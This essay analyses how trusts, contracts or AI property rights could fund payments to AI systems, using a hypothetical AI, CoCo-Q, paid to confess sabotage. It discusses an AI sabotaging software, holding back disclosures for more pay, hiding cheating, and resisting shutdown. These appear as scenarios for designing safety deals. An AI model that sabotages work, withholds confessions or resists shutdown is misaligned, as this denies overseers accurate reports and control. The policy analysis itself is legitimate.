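The developer could also pay for the confession in stages. CoCo-Q would reveal one act of sabotage, see the trustees make a donation, and then reveal the next, so each donation would give it evidence about the following one. But the developer needs to know about all the sabotage quickly, since any undisclosed sabotage is still in its software, and an AI that is paid for each disclosure has a reason to hold some back. Staged payment works better for continuing good behaviour than for a single confession.

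### Paying the carer

Rounds proposes a trust that pays an annuity to the pet's carer. Courts' power to reduce pet trusts does not cover the annuity because the carer is a human beneficiary. The owner sets up the trust while she is alive and transfers both the pet and the money to it, so the trustee owns the pet and can stop paying a carer who neglects it. The other beneficiaries are also people, so all of them can sue, and Rounds argues that their conflicting financial interests give them reasons to do so.

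He objects to the conflict between the pet and the people who take the surplus. He also objects that the UTC's pet section leaves it unclear to whom an enforcer owes her duties, and he doubts that anyone can owe an enforceable duty to a cat. Delaware's new text makes an enforcer a fiduciary but doesn't specify to whom she owes her duties.

An AI version would give the trustee a copy of the model's weights and make a company that runs computers the carer. The trustee could move the model if the company ran it badly, and would need permission not to make the property earn money, as Rounds gives the owner of a pet. Rounds also sets a generous time limit, which is twenty years after the death of the last survivor of a fixed group of people. If a developer named a dozen babies born in 2027 and the last survivor lived to ninety, the trust could run until 2137.

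The form protects the carer's money better than the AI's. Rounds lets the trust pay only "reasonable" costs for the pet, and a judge could ask what is reasonable for a model. A vet can tell whether a dog is underfed, but the trustee might have only the model's or the company's account of how well the model was running. The trustee would also hold the weights of a model that had confessed to sabotage, and a developer would have good reason to refuse that arrangement.

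### Licorice

Rounds has since used a Massachusetts case to argue for his form. Theresa Jablonski made a will in 2013 that left her whole estate in trust for her cocker spaniel, Licorice, and any other pet she had when she died. After the last animal died, the trustees were to give what remained to a charity of their choice. But Licorice died in 2017, and Jablonski had no pets when she died in 2019. Her niece Ann argued that a charity should have the estate. Three other nieces and nephews argued that the will had failed, so the estate should go to Jablonski's family.

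The trial judge agreed with Ann, holding that the gift to Licorice had failed and that the charity should take the estate instead. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set this decision aside in *In the Matter of the Estate of Theresa A. Jablonski* (2023) and sent the case back. It held that the trust had ended when Licorice died, two years before it could receive any money. Whether Jablonski wanted a charity to have the estate even if the dog died first was a question of fact, and the will was not clear enough to settle it. Courts in California and New York had given the money to charities in similar cases, but there the owners had named particular animal charities. If no clear intention emerged, the estate would go to the family. The court did not choose between the family and a charity, and nobody had asked it to reduce the amount.

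Rounds argues on JD Supra that the trial judge was right. The will sent any failed gift back to the trustees of the Licorice trust, and he reads this as creating a second trust from which the charity could benefit. He concludes that a standard pet trust in a will needs extra terms to cover every contingency.

The case is weak evidence against the statutory form, because one sentence beginning "If Licorice dies before me" would have prevented the dispute. Rounds admits that his own form has a similar gap, since the pet may outlive the trust's fixed term. He suggests that the trustee should then keep legal title until the pet dies. One advantage of his form is that a dog's early death does not leave the trust empty, because the owner funds it while she is alive and it has human beneficiaries from the start. Conn Kavanaugh's *Leaving Money for Fido* draws a simpler lesson from the case, which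 is to specify who gets the money if the trust fails and to update the document when a pet dies.

A developer could create the same problem by promising to fund the trust later, perhaps after its engineers had checked the confession. If nobody held a copy of the model by then, a judge who followed *Jablonski* might find that the trust had ended before it received any money, in which case the developer would keep the money. The developer should fund the trust on the day the AI agrees, and the trust document should name who takes the money if the model no longer exists.

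### A promise without legal force

In June 2025, Nardo published a scheme that also pays humans, but through contracts instead of a trust, and credited it to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. Nardo suggests sixteen people whom AIs might trust to spend the money as the AIs ask, among them the philosopher Toby Ord and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Each person has to publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer, because a contract normally requires both sides to take on an obligation.

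No court could cut the payment as excessive, but once one of these people had the money, the AI could rely only on her promise. She would be in much the same position as Jo Ellen Phillips, who held $25,000 for two dogs, except that no court would order her to give the money back. If she went bankrupt, her creditors could take it, and if she died, her heirs would have made no promise to the AI.

The AI may still receive more money if the arrangement relies on people's honour rather than the law. Suppose that ten people receive $1 million each and that each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise. The AI's expected sum is $8 million, compared with $3.44 million from equally reliable trustees who faced a 60 per cent chance of a cut. Using ten people instead of one does not raise the expected sum, but it makes a total loss very unlikely unless they all fail for the same reason. A law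 against spending money for AIs, or a change in public opinion, could affect all ten at once.

Making the promise binding would bring back the risk that a judge cuts the amount. The UTC allows a person to hold a contractual right as a trustee, so if the ten people signed documents binding them to use the money only for the AI, each would probably become the trustee of a purpose trust.

Rounds's idea of a conditional payment offers a compromise. A trust could pay a human beneficiary $1 million a year for ten years and let her keep 15 per cent, but only while she could show that she had spent the rest as the AI asked. If she kept a whole payment, she would gain $1 million but lose her share of all the later ones. With seven or more payments left, counting the current one, she earns more by being honest. With six left, she would earn only $900,000 that way, so the last $6 million depends on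 her honour. If the trust made forty quarterly payments of $250,000, only the last six, or $1.5 million, would depend on it. A judge might treat a beneficiary who has to pass on 85 per cent of her money as a trustee, so the share she keeps should be large enough to look like a real benefit.

Nardo says that the less an AI trusts courts to decide new kinds of cases in its favour, and the more it trusts particular people, the more it should prefer contracts with people to a foundation. Nardo would use whichever scheme the AIs find most convincing. But humans also have to trust the people who hold the money, since those people would judge when it was safe to pay. A commenter thought perhaps three to five of the sixteen could do that job.

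### Letting the AI own the money

If an AI could own property, it would not need any of these substitutes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries in order to make humans safer. They use game theory to argue that under present law, an AI with different goals from ours expects humans to shut it down or reprogram it, humans expect it to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. Trade changes this because each exchange benefits both sides and a war would end future exchanges.

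Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, CoCo-Q could sue for the $10 million it was owed for its confession. If the money were in a trust, CoCo-Q would be an ordinary beneficiary and the reduction clause would not apply. The right to own property matters as much as the right to make contracts, since an AI that could not keep its earnings would gain nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein also expect rights to make AIs easier to punish, because an AI that owns property can lose it.

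They do not think contracts can secure every promise. If humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other and one side broke the agreement, the other could not sue because it would no longer exist. They rely instead on many small bargains, which is another reason to pay in stages. Nardo doubts that legal personhood for AIs is desirable and does not expect it to be feasible within five to ten years. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have already legislated against it. For a deal in 2027, a trust or a contract with a human is the realistic choice.

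### What a statute for AI trusts would have to settle

A state could instead pass a statute for AI trusts, as states did for pet trusts, without changing the AI's legal status. Legislators could take much of the wording from Delaware's purpose-trust section, but they would have to answer some questions that did not come up with pets.

- **The amount.** Legislators would have to choose between a fixed cap and a court's judgment of what the AI needs. If they kept the reduction power, they should bar the developer from receiving the surplus, whatever the document provides. A state could not fully protect the fund from the developer's creditors, because bankruptcy is a matter of federal law.
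- **Gift or payment.** The statute should expressly cover trusts that come out of a bargain, so that an enforcer can safely argue that the money is payment.
- **The model.** The document would need a way to identify the covered weights, a date on which the list of models closes, and a rule for a model that disappears before the money arrives.
- **The enforcer.** She would need access to the model, payment for her costs, and independence from the developer. No change to the trust should take effect while her post is vacant.
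- **Claims for damage.** Legislators would have to decide whether people whom the AI has harmed can be paid from the fund. Aflatooni would let a court weigh such a claim against the cost of a pet's future care, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI's wages.
- **Personhood.** The statute should provide that the trust gives the AI no legal rights, so that it does not conflict with a ban like Utah's.

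The hardest question is who decides whether the AI kept its side of the bargain. Pet trusts don't raise this question, because a pet has no bargain to keep. If the developer decides, it can avoid paying by accusing the AI of cheating. If the trustees must pay unless somebody proves cheating, an AI that hides its cheating well may still be paid. A sensible rule would put the burden of proof on the developer and have independent investigators examine the records. If the investigators had reached no conclusion by a fixed date, the trust would have to pay, but only in donations.

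A later legislature could also change the rules for existing trusts. Delaware's 2025 act applies to trusts "whenever created". That act improved the position of enforcers, but a later one could add a reduction power to every existing AI trust in the same way. Legislators could promise that later changes would affect only new trusts, but their successors could repeal that promise. A charity with a fixed share of the fund could at least argue in court that the new law had taken its property, which the AI could not do.
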